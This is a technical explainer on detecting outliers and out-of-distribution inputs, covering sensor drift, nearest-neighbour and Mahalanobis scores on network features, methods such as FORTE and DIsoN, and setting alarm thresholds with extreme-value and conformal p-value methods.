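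One of several explanations proposed since is typicality. Like the all-zero vector, an unfamiliar image may have a high density but lie outside the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore tested whether the likelihoods of a group of images were close to the value expected for training data, and rejected groups whose likelihoods were too high or too low. But when Glow was trained on faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images were even closer to the expected value than those of new faces. No threshold could reliably reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the faces. Two other kinds of model had less overlap on the same data, so the result depends on the model as well as the images.

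Another explanation is input complexity. Images with little detail often get high likelihoods whatever they show. They also compress into small files, so one correction subtracts the compressed size, in bits, from −log₂ p(x). This raises the score of an image with little detail relative to a detailed one with the same likelihood.

A more basic difficulty is that density depends on the coordinates. Suppose the natural logarithm of a pressure has a standard normal distribution. On the logarithmic scale, the density is 0.40 at a pressure of 1 and 0.24 at 0.37, so 0.37 looks more unusual. On the ordinary scale, the density is still 0.40 at 1 but 0.66 at 0.37, so 1 looks more unusual. Both models are correct. Changing from pascals to kilopascals keeps the ranking, but a non-linear change of scale can reverse it.

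Models also make errors in estimating likelihoods, and Ganguly and colleagues cite work showing that these errors can give unfamiliar images the same likelihoods as familiar ones. They also discuss typicality and other explanations, and researchers have not agreed on a single cause. But it is well established that likelihood alone does not reliably identify unfamiliar images.

Later methods therefore use more than one measurement. Ganguly and colleagues describe an earlier method, DoSE, that computes several statistics from a generative model, learns how they are distributed over the training data, and flags inputs whose statistics are rare in that data. Their own method applies the same idea to features from pretrained neural networks.

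### Windows of time

Detecting a flat pressure signal requires several consecutive readings, so engineers often feed the detector a sliding window. If a machine has 100 channels and each window holds 60 readings per channel, the input has 6,000 dimensions.

A longer window makes brief faults harder to detect and can make persistent ones easier. Suppose all 6,000 values are independent with a standard deviation of 1. A single reading that is 5 too high raises the squared distance by 0.23 times its standard deviation, compared with 1.8 times for a detector that scores one moment at a time. If the sensor reads 5 too high throughout the window, the squared distance rises by 1,500, or 13.7 times its standard deviation.

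Real readings are rarely independent, which reduces the benefit. If every healthy channel stayed constant during the window, the other 59 readings would add no information, and the persistent fault would again add only 1.8 standard deviations.

Even with windowing, a detector can miss the flat signal. If the pressure normally follows a steady wave, its windows form a ring around the flat signal, which a single Gaussian will miss, as in the earlier ring example. A simple remedy is to add each channel's standard deviation within the window as a feature. Replacing each channel's 60 readings with their mean, standard deviation and slope also cuts the 6,000 dimensions to 300, but discards the shape of the signal.

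Consecutive 60-minute windows that start a minute apart share 59 of their 60 readings. A year contains about 525,600 such windows but only 8,760 that do not overlap. If a machine sticks in an unusual state for several hours, the training data will contain hundreds of nearly identical windows. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 20 may then treat the state as normal. Engineers can reduce this effect by excluding neighbours that overlap in time.

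The overlap also makes random splits misleading, because almost identical windows end up in both the training and test sets. Separating the sets by date, with a gap at least as long as the window, avoids this.

### Slow drift

A drifting sensor may look normal at every step. If its error grows by 0.01 standard deviations an hour, it will read 5 standard deviations too high after 500 hours, but the change within any one-hour window is far too small to notice.

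A detector can miss this drift completely if it keeps updating its training data. When the reference is the average of the last 24 hours, the drifting sensor is never more than about 0.12 standard deviations above it, apart from ordinary noise. A fixed reference from when the machine was known to be healthy would eventually expose the drift, but it may also raise alarms about seasonal changes and harmless ageing. Engineers can keep both references, using the recent one to detect sudden changes and the fixed one to detect slow ones.

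Averaging also helps. If the readings are independent, the average of 60 has a standard deviation of 0.13, so an offset of 0.5 becomes 3.9 standard deviations. The gain is smaller when successive readings are correlated. Comparing the sensor with related sensors can reveal the drift sooner, unless they all drift together.

### Scores designed to resist concentration

Angiulli designed the concentration free outlier factor (CFOF) so that its values stay spread out in high dimensions. A point's score is the smallest neighbour-list size at which the point appears in the lists of a chosen fraction of the data. In an example with 14 points, the outlier has to appear in three lists, including its own. This happens only when the lists reach 10 points each, so its score is 10, or 10/14 as a fraction of the data.

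Angiulli proves that CFOF scores do not concentrate and derives their values for large numbers of independent features. For normally distributed data and a chosen fraction of 1%, a point at the average squared distance from the mean scores about 0.03. The input with one faulty channel scores about 0.06, while a normal input at the edge of the top 1% scores about 0.29.

CFOF solves the problem of nearly equal scores, but it ranks points in the same order as their squared distance from the mean, so a single faulty channel is no easier to find. About 29% of normal inputs still score higher than the average faulty one.

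The isolation kernel of Ting, Zhu and colleagues measures how similar two inputs are. It draws t small samples of ψ training points each and uses each sample to divide the space into cells, where a cell contains everything closer to one sampled point than to the others. The similarity of two inputs is the share of these t divisions in which they fall into the same cell. Ting, Zhu and colleagues prove that two independently drawn inputs fall into the same cell in all t divisions with probability at most 1/ψᵗ, whatever the number of dimensions.

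This result shows that the method can tell two inputs apart, but a detector must also identify which one is abnormal. In the 1,000-channel example, the fault adds a similar amount to the input's squared distance from every sampled point. The closest sampled point therefore often stays the same, which leaves the input in the same cell as without the fault. Ting, Zhu and colleagues report good results for searching, clustering and classification, but these do not show that the kernel can detect one bad sensor among 1,000.

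### Projecting the data

Random projection replaces many channels with a few random combinations of them. It roughly preserves distances between points, but Ting, Zhu and colleagues note that those distances still concentrate. Random projection also makes the single fault harder to detect. Projecting 1,000 channels onto 10 random perpendicular directions reduces the fault's contribution from 25 to 0.25 on average, or 0.06 standard deviations.

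Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most. For the machine whose channels all follow the load, the first direction is essentially the average of all the channels. An offset of 5 on one channel changes that average by only 0.005, so a detector that keeps only this direction will miss the fault.

The useful information is in the residuals, the differences between the readings and the values that the main directions predict. A range check on the raw channel would miss an offset of 0.5, because the channel varies by about 1 as the load changes. The same offset is about five times the noise in that channel's residual, and an alarm on the largest residual would catch it about 72% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

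### Dividing the channels into groups

Subspace methods score small groups of channels. If one of 1,000 channels is faulty, a random group of 10 has a 1% chance of including it. A detector needs about 300 such groups for a 95% chance that at least one includes the faulty channel. Averaging the 300 scores would hide the fault, because only about three of the groups contain it. Taking the highest score avoids this, but each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm.

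Engineers who know the machine can group the channels by subsystem, so that every channel is in at least one group. Grouping related channels also lets a detector find unusual combinations of readings, such as those from a warm but idle engine, which separate range checks would miss.

The table compares three detectors on 1,000 independent channels, again with 1% of normal inputs raising an alarm. One fault adds 5 to a single channel, and the other adds 0.5 to every channel.

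| What raises the alarm | Catches 5 on one channel | Catches 0.5 on every channel |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance over all 1,000 channels | 4% | over 99% |
| Largest squared distance among 100 groups of 10 | 45% | 11% |
| Largest deviation on one channel | 72% | 4% |

Engineers can combine the three detectors, since no single one is good at catching both kinds of fault. If each gets a third of the permitted false alarms, together they will catch at least 64% of the faults that affect one channel and about 99% of those that affect every channel.

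## Does it help to score a neural network's internal features?

Scoring a network's internal features often helps with images, because raw pixel values are a poor guide to what a picture shows. But the features keep mainly the information the network needed during training, so an input can differ from the training data in ways they don't reflect.

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the values from the previous layer into new ones. In an image classifier, the early layers respond to edges and colours, and the later ones to whatever separates the classes. The values just before the final classification step form a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called a feature vector or embedding. A detector can treat this vector like any other set of sensor readings:

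1. Pass every training image through the trained network and record the values of one hidden layer.
2. Rescale each vector, usually to length 1.
3. Store the vectors, or fit a Gaussian or an isolation forest to them.
4. Pass each new input through the same network and score its vector.

The network itself does not change, so it classifies as accurately as before.

### Deep kNN

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) took the feature vector φ(x) from a network's second-to-last layer and scaled it to length 1, giving z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖. Their outlier score, r_k(z), is the distance from z to its k-th nearest stored training vector. They set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images raise an alarm, so setting it requires no unfamiliar images.

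Dividing by length matters because familiar images tend to produce longer vectors than unfamiliar ones. Suppose a network has two features, and its training images lie at (10, 0) and (0, 10). A new image of a familiar kind gives (20, 2), and an unfamiliar one gives (3, 3). The familiar image is 10.2 from its nearest training vector and the unfamiliar one only 7.6, so the familiar image looks more unusual. After rescaling, the distances are 0.10 and 0.77, so the unfamiliar image correctly looks more unusual. In one test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the detector missed 38% of unfamiliar images with rescaling and about 99% without it, the latter figure being implied by the improvement that Sun and colleagues report.

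They compared kNN with two other scores on the same networks. One is the highest class probability the network assigns, where a low value counts as unusual, and the other is a Mahalanobis distance. They also tried contrastive training, which teaches a network to place images of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar images missed at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

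| Score | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, contrastive | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 58% | – | 67% | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38% | 17% | 87% | 63% |
| kNN distance | 29% | 11% | 55% | 38% |

On CIFAR-10, contrastive training reduced the number of outliers kNN missed by more than switching from Mahalanobis distance to kNN did. An engineer who can retrain the network may therefore gain more from better features than from a better detector.

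On ImageNet, kNN had a better average than the energy score, which combines all of the network's class outputs into one number, but only because it did well on pictures of textures. With ordinary training, kNN missed only 11% of the textures but 78% of scenes from a collection called Places. The energy score missed fewer images than kNN on the other three of the four test collections.

Storage need not be an obstacle. A million training images with 2,048 four-byte features each take up about 8 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors and reduced k from 1,000 to 10 to keep the same ratio of k to stored vectors. The contrastively trained network then missed 39% of outliers instead of 38%, and the time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, about the same as when scoring by the highest class probability.

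### One Gaussian per class

The Mahalanobis score on features dates from 2018. It fits one Gaussian to each class, with a separate mean μ_c for class c but usually one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The class labels already separate the groups in the data, so engineers do not need a clustering algorithm to find them.

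Sun and colleagues tested whether the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and found that they do not. With thousands of images per class, such a test can reject the Gaussian assumption because of a small, harmless deviation, so the detection results are better evidence. These are mixed on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the Mahalanobis score missed 9% of the house-number images in SVHN, while kNN missed 28%, but it missed 84% of the scenes in Places, while kNN missed 48%. On ImageNet it did much worse on average, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the larger number of classes and the more complex data.

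A better fit to the training features does not guarantee better detection either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) fitted Gaussians to ImageNet features, then gradually replaced the Gaussians' covariance matrix with one that treats all features as independent and equally variable. As they did this, the Gaussians fitted new images of familiar kinds less and less well, but detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved.

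### Isolation forests and LOF inside a network

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks With Isolation Forest*, Luan, Gu and colleagues (2021) built a runtime monitor that applies an isolation forest or LOF to one or more hidden layers. They judged LOF promising on precision, recall, accuracy and computing time during testing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest* (2020) fits a forest to the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, which still records where in the image each pattern occurs.

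Sun and colleagues compared the older detectors on the contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network. kNN missed 11% of unfamiliar images, LOF 40% and isolation forest 65%. Their AUROCs were 0.98, 0.93 and 0.77. Isolation forest's weak result is consistent with its tendency to miss points between clusters, since a classifier's features form one cluster per class and unfamiliar images often fall in the gaps.

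Earlier layers are sometimes better than the last layer for detecting outliers, because blur or a strange texture may show up clearly in an early layer and disappear in later ones. In *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) therefore train a one-class SVM on each of several intermediate layers and use a rule to choose the best layer for each input.

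An outlier detector can also score the network's final output instead of its hidden layers. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, fitted an isolation forest to the class probabilities that a network assigned to a validation set. This needs no access to the network's internals, which helps when a supplier delivers the network as a closed product. They also trained a supervised gradient boosting classifier to separate these probabilities from those for photographs of food. The table shows the mean AUROC over six collections of unfamiliar images.

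| What the network classifies | Highest class probability | Isolation forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 196 models of car | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Diseases of cassava plants | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

On average, the forest does no better than using the highest probability as the score. Its poor result on CIFAR-100 may have to do with the subsamples, because 256 points spread over 100 classes leave only two or three per class. But the forest beat the simple score on the car data, which have even more classes, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Gradient boosting clearly performed best, although the food pictures did not resemble any of the test collections.

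### Near and far inputs

Researchers call an unfamiliar input "near" if it resembles the training data and "far" if it does not. There is no sharp line between the two, but detectors perform very differently on them. For example, with the contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network of Sun and colleagues, kNN missed 2% of the house numbers but 39% of the images in CIFAR-100, which are small photographs of other animals and objects.

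OpenOOD is a benchmark for comparing OOD detectors on the same data, and OpenMIBOOD (2025) is a medical counterpart. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used a part of OpenMIBOOD containing small image patches from stained tissue. The network had learned to recognise dividing cells in one type of tissue. The near-OOD inputs came from seven sets with other cancer types, scanners or staining procedures, and the far-OOD inputs came from two different medical applications. The table gives the mean AUROC of existing detectors.

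| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance on features | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| ViM, which combines features with class outputs | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| CIDER, trained to form compact classes | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| PALM, trained with several centres per class | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Deep isolation forest | 0.39 | 0.24 |

PALM detects far inputs almost perfectly but is only slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance on near ones, where its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 across sets. A hospital is more likely to buy a new scanner than to submit slides from an unrelated test, so the results on near inputs are more relevant to safety.

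The isolation forest ranks unfamiliar tissue as more normal than familiar tissue. One possible reason is that unfamiliar images produce shorter feature vectors, with values close to zero. Many training values also lie there, so the forest needs more cuts to isolate these images. Wagner and colleagues do not test this explanation.

On the original OpenOOD benchmark, the leading entries that Ganguly and colleagues selected for comparison used a vision transformer, a type of large image network, trained in the ordinary way. The detectors scored either its highest class output or a relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the plain Mahalanobis distance minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. Li and colleagues found that, for vision transformers, the relative distance did little or no better than the plain one when the unfamiliar images were ImageNet images similar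 to the training data. Leading on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on other images.

### What a classifier leaves out

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot solve the underlying problem. A feature-based detector checks whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, but it is supposed to detect whether the input came from a different distribution. It therefore misses inputs from a different distribution when their features resemble those of the training data.

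A detector that uses only the features φ(x) gives every input a score s(φ(x)), so two inputs with the same features get the same score, whichever method computes it. If a class of foreign inputs has the same distribution of features as a familiar class, any threshold that catches half of the foreign inputs also rejects half of the inputs in the familiar class.

Training can produce this overlap because a classifier can do well without learning distinctions that its classes do not require. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

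The same can happen with sensor data. Suppose a network learns to tell a balanced pump from an unbalanced one, and vibration alone is enough. The network may then ignore the temperature channel. An overheating pump with ordinary vibration would then produce the same features as a healthy one, so no feature-based score could flag it, although a range check on the raw temperature would.

To estimate how common the overlap is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, and even the oracle could not cleanly separate the more difficult collections. They overstate this result when they treat the oracle's remaining error as a limit that no feature-based detector can beat. A linear classifier can only separate points with a flat boundary, so it would fail on anomalies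 at the centre of a ring of familiar points, which kNN finds easily. But the oracle was trained on the anomalies, which a real detector such as kNN never sees in advance, so its errors still suggest substantial overlap.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, most of them may be irrelevant to a particular foreign input. Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in the features, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 0.10 on average. Directions that worked for one collection of images made detection worse on others. As with irrelevant sensor channels, engineers cannot select the useful directions in advance.

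Another weakness of scores based on the class outputs is that they measure doubt about the label. A network may give similar outputs for two correct labels when a photograph shows a keyboard and a mug on a desk, even though the photograph is familiar. In tests by Li and colleagues, these scores separated ImageNet pictures that fit several labels from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also often confident about pictures of striped patterns, which belong to no ImageNet class, and detection of these was close to chance. Adding the two kinds of score helped on some collections but not on others.

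Covariate shift causes a different conflict. Designers build image networks to give the same answer when an object moves within the picture or the lighting changes. The better they succeed, the less information the features contain about the change. For example, if a network recognises a runway equally well in fog, its features may be of little use for detecting that the aircraft is outside its design domain.

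### Larger models and examples of outliers

Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, so fewer foreign inputs should overlap with familiar ones. Li and colleagues found that this does happen, but slowly. They used ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images of objects outside the usual 1,000 classes. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a score based on the highest class output missed 85% of these images with a small network, ResNet-18. It still missed 45% with the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on a huge collection of images from the internet. The oracle's remaining error with this model was over 5%, and existing detectors did worse.

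Some of the gains may also come from earlier training on the kinds of objects used in the test. In a comparison of 54 models, detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for models that had first trained on ImageNet-21K. The ImageNet-OOD pictures come from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already learned about the supposedly unfamiliar objects. Such training is useful if the hazard is a known kind of object, but the test results exaggerate how well a model will detect something absent from all of its training data.

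Outlier exposure adds examples of outliers to the training data. The network learns to classify familiar images as usual and to assign equal probability to every class for outliers. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network this way and another without outliers. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new kinds of object, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had been changed by, for example, noise or blur. For a landing camera, this could mean rejecting more strange objects but failing to recognise the runway more often in poor images.

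A related idea is to give the network an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class because they resemble cups, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Diers and Pigorsch had a more encouraging result with gradient boosting, where food pictures helped the model detect cars, textures and house numbers. But those inputs were mostly far from the training data, and neither experiment shows that a few chosen examples can cover inputs near it.

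Li and colleagues also considered methods that estimate the uncertainty in a model's parameters, for instance by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. This kind of uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. In their experiment, adding more familiar data to the training set made detection worse, even though the foreign inputs were still just as different from the familiar ones.

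### Features trained without the task's labels

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector can use features from a separate network trained for a broader purpose. Those features may distinguish a cat from a dog even if the classifier's own features do not.

FORTE, the method of Ganguly and colleagues, combines features from three such networks. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, ViT-MSN to give similar features to complete and partly hidden views of the same image, and DINOv2 to imitate another network. None needs the labels of the task. FORTE then computes four statistics from nearest-neighbour distances. Two use the distance from each training image to its k-th nearest neighbour. They record whether a new image lies within that distance of at least one training image, and count how many training images it is that close to. The other two use the distance from the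 new image to its own neighbours among the test images. They record how many training images lie within that distance, and whether the nearest one does. A density model fitted to these statistics on familiar data gives the final score.

Ganguly and colleagues report better results than both supervised and unsupervised methods on established benchmarks. Their theoretical justification assumes that familiar and foreign features form two Gaussian clouds with clearly different centres. Li and colleagues dispute this assumption, so the theory does not settle the disagreement. The choice of score also matters. Ganguly and colleagues note that DINOv2 features performed poorly on OpenOOD when researchers trained a simple classifier on them and used its highest output to detect foreign images.

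Two of FORTE's statistics need other test images for comparison, so the method works better for screening a batch of images than for a camera that must accept or reject each frame as it arrives. A monitor with separate networks also needs more computation than one that reuses the classifier's features.

No set of features can determine what should count as foreign. Li and colleagues give the example of a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, a model that learns the frequency of every breed will rank a typical dog as 100 times as unusual as a typical cat. That ranking would be sensible for finding rare breeds but useless for finding objects that are not pets. General-purpose features widen the range of differences a detector can detect, but designers still have to decide which differences matter. They also have to decide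 separately whether to look for the model's errors instead of novelty.

### Isolating an image by training a network

Wagner and colleagues compare each new image directly with the training data. Their method, the isolation network, is based on the isolation forest but replaces random cuts with training. For every new image, a network learns to separate that image from the training set, and the detector counts the training steps this takes. A foreign image should take fewer steps than a familiar one because something sets it apart from the training set.

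The network starts with the features of the existing medical classifier and a new output, which is trained to distinguish the new image from the training data. Training stops when the network has recognised the new image in five consecutive checks and classifies at least 85% of the training images correctly. Needing few training steps indicates that the image is unusual. The network sees randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured versions of the image, because it could otherwise memorise the image. Without these changes, familiar and foreign skin images took about the same number of steps, and the AUROC was about 0.14 lower.

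This partly answers Li and colleagues' objection, because the features can change during training. If the original classifier had discarded the difference between cats and dogs, the isolation network could learn it again. The isolation network also needs no examples of foreign images, since the new image itself provides the contrast.

Hospitals often cannot receive the training images, for privacy or ownership reasons. DIsoN (decentralized isolation networks) therefore divides the training between two sites. The hospital updates the network on the new image, the supplier updates it on the training data, and the two exchange only the network's parameters. After each round they average the two versions, giving the supplier's a weight of 0.8. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with one training step per round and suitable weights, this gives the same result as training in one place. In practice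 they use more steps per round to reduce communication, so the match is only approximate.

A refined version compares the new image only with training images of the class that the medical classifier predicts for it. This could also help catch the classifier's errors. If the classifier assigns a familiar image to the wrong class, the method compares the image with the wrong group and may isolate it quickly, which would raise an alarm.

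Wagner and colleagues tested this version on three collections in which the foreign images contained an object that was absent from the training data.

| Images | Foreign object | Mahalanobis distance | CIDER | DIsoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Pacemaker | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Skin lesions | Ruler | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Breast ultrasound | Written annotations | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

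On the tissue patches, DIsoN had a mean AUROC of 0.69 on near inputs, better than every detector in the earlier table, and 0.98 on far inputs, just behind PALM. The improvement is consistent but modest where detection is hardest. These results measure novelty rather than harm, because a pacemaker or a ruler makes an image unusual but doesn't necessarily make the diagnosis wrong.

The comparison does not include deep kNN, the obvious alternative when a hospital is allowed to store the training features. DIsoN takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes per image. A radiology department could wait that long for a result, but the method is too slow for use on an aircraft during its final approach.

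## How is the alarm threshold set when dangerous cases are rare?

Engineers usually set the threshold from recordings of normal operation, because they have plenty of them. They can use these recordings to set the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, which depends on how high dangerous inputs score.

Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a hazard's scores follow the same curve but with a mean of 4, the detector misses 5% of the hazardous inputs. With a mean of 2 it misses 63%, and with a mean of 0, the same as normal data, it misses 99%. The normal scores are identical in all three cases, so an engineer cannot tell from them which case applies.

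### Quantiles and the contamination setting

The simplest method is to score normal inputs held out from training and set the threshold at a high quantile of their scores. With 10,000 such scores, a threshold at the 100th highest gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Training inputs are a poor substitute because many detectors give them lower scores than new normal inputs, so the threshold would be too low and cause extra false alarms.

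In scikit-learn and similar libraries, the user can enter a "contamination" value, the expected share of anomalies in the training data. The software then sets the threshold at the quantile of the training scores that flags this share as anomalous. A wrong estimate can cause false alarms or missed anomalies even when the detector ranks cases well.

Of the 525,600 readings from the pump, 15,768 (3%) came from the failing bearing. Suppose a detector gives all of these higher anomaly scores than the normal readings. If it is set to flag the top 3% of scores, it flags exactly the faulty readings. If the fault rate is guessed at 1%, it raises 5,256 alarms and misses two-thirds of the faulty readings. If the guess is 10%, it raises 52,560 alarms, of which 36,792 are false.

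By default, scikit-learn's isolation forest uses a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the score of an average path, instead of a guess at the fraction of outliers. This is no safer, since the depth formula puts about a third of 256 evenly spaced normal readings above the cut-off.

Klüttermann and Müller (2025), in *Rare anomalies require large datasets*, point out that a threshold usually flags a fraction of the data whether or not it contains any anomalies. They investigated how much data it takes just to show that anomalies exist. They generated 100 artificial data sets, trained five detectors on clean data, and used statistical tests to compare the scores of clean and mixed data. For a share η of anomalies, the tests succeeded about half the time once the number of inputs reached

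N ≈ a/η²,

where a ranged from about 2 for the best detector, HBOS, to about 30 for the worst, PCA. With 1% anomalies, HBOS needs about 20,000 inputs. The square arises because the number of anomalies, ηN, has to stand out from random variation in the normal scores, which grows with √N. Extreme anomalies may need far less data, since one score far above anything in normal operation can be convincing by itself. For milder faults, engineers often cannot tell from the data whether the right contamination setting is 0.1% or zero.

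### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one input in a million is hazardous, and a detector catches 95% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A million inputs then produce 0.95 correct alarms on average and about 10,000 false ones, so only one alarm in about 10,500 is real. Catching every hazard would barely change that ratio, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make one alarm in about 106 real.

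A low false-alarm rate can still produce frequent alarms. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives 36 false alarms an hour. If one image in a million shows a hazard, a hazard appears about every 28 hours, after roughly 1,000 false alarms. Operators are likely to stop paying attention long before then, and an automatic monitor would have rejected about 1,000 usable images.

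It is therefore easier to start from the number of false alarms that operators can tolerate. One false alarm per 100 hours of this camera's operation corresponds to a rate of about 1 in 3.6 million images. Measuring this rate directly takes many millions of independent normal images.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme-value methods estimate very low false-alarm rates from less data. The engineer picks a high level u, collects the normal scores above it, and fits a curve to the amounts y by which they exceed it. For many distributions, a generalised Pareto curve fits well if u is high enough:

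P(score > u + y, given score > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ describes how slowly the tail dies away. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose 50 of 5,000 normal scores exceed 10, by an average of 1. If these excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ = 0 and scale σ = 1, the threshold for one false alarm per million inputs is 19.2. With ξ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8, which give the same average excess, it is 31.2. Fifty values may not be enough to tell which distribution is correct. An engineer who assumes the first when the second is correct will get about 25 false alarms per million inputs instead of one.

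The method also needs a score that keeps rising as inputs become more unusual, as a nearest-neighbour distance does. With one feature, an isolation forest's score stays constant beyond the training range, and Zheng and colleagues show that a new input between two training points gets an isolation depth between theirs. No new input can therefore score higher than the highest-scoring training point, so a threshold extrapolated above that score would never raise an alarm.

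### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A monitor can also be set to act only after several consecutive alarms. If false alarms on successive images were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce the camera's 36 false alarms an hour to about one every 28,000 hours.

Successive images are rarely independent, however, because sun glare that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next. Suppose that after each false alarm there is a 90% chance of another on the next image. The 36 alarms then come in 3.6 bursts an hour on average, and 2.9 of these bursts last at least three images. Waiting for three alarms in a row therefore removes only about a fifth of the bursts.

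Waiting for three flagged images in a row delays the alarm even when the rule works well. The third image arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 14 metres in that time. The monitor also cannot react to a hazard that appears in only one or two images. If the detector has a 50% chance of flagging a persistent hazard in each image, independently of the others, the first flag takes two images on average, but three flags in a row take an average of 14 images, or 1.4 seconds.

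Requiring three alarms among the last five images is a compromise. This rule detects that hazard within its first five images 50% of the time, compared with 25% for three in a row, but it triggers falsely about six times as often if false alarms are independent. The best rule depends on how fast the hazard develops, because a landing system cannot wait for hours as a monitor for a slowly failing bearing can.

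### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any outlier score into a number that an engineer can compare directly with a chosen false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the method for scores that are low for outliers. When high scores are unusual, it works as follows:

1. Train the detector on one part of the clean data.
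2. Score the other part, called the calibration set, which contains n inputs.
3. Score the new input and count the calibration scores that are at least as high.
4. Calculate p = (1 + count)/(n + 1), and raise an alarm if p is no larger than the chosen false-alarm rate.

Suppose the nine calibration scores are 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.5, 3.1 and 4.0. A new input with a score of 2.8 has two calibration scores above it, so p is (2 + 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.3. Any score above 4.0, whether 5 or 500, gives a p of 1/10, so nine calibration inputs allow a false-alarm rate of 10% but nothing lower. A rate of 1% needs at least 99 calibration inputs, and a rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

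The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new normal input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it comes first 10% of the time. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores.

Conformal p-values limit false alarms even when the detector is useless, but they do not limit missed hazards. If the scores were random numbers, a monitor set to a 1% false-alarm rate would raise alarms on 1% of normal inputs and 1% of hazards, missing the other 99%.

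Bates and colleagues stress that even the limit on false alarms holds only on average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With 99 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, about 13% of calibration sets give an actual false-alarm rate above 2%. With 999 inputs, only about 0.5% do. If a manufacturer uses the same calibration set for its whole fleet and that set gives a high rate, every aircraft has that high rate. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid at every threshold simultaneously for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but these can make the detector less sensitive.

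Fisher's test combines p-values to decide whether a batch, such as all the images from one flight, contains any outliers. The test assumes that the p-values are independent, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a monitor's p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large batches three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher's test designed to reject 5% of clean batches rejects 20.5%.

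The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, still works on average despite this dependence. But it needs a large calibration set when hazards are rare. Flagging one hazard among a million inputs while limiting that share to 5% requires a p-value of at most 0.05/1,000,000, and therefore about 20 million calibration scores.

### Drift and dependence over time

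Sensors age and seasons change, so new normal inputs stop being exchangeable with the calibration set. If the bell curve of normal scores shifts upwards by half a standard deviation, the threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 3.4% instead of 1%, and operators would notice the extra alarms. If all scores shift downwards by the same amount, the miss rate for the hazard with a mean score of 4 rises from 5% to 12%, but operators would see no sign of a problem in the alarm record, because the false-alarm rate falls to 0.2%.

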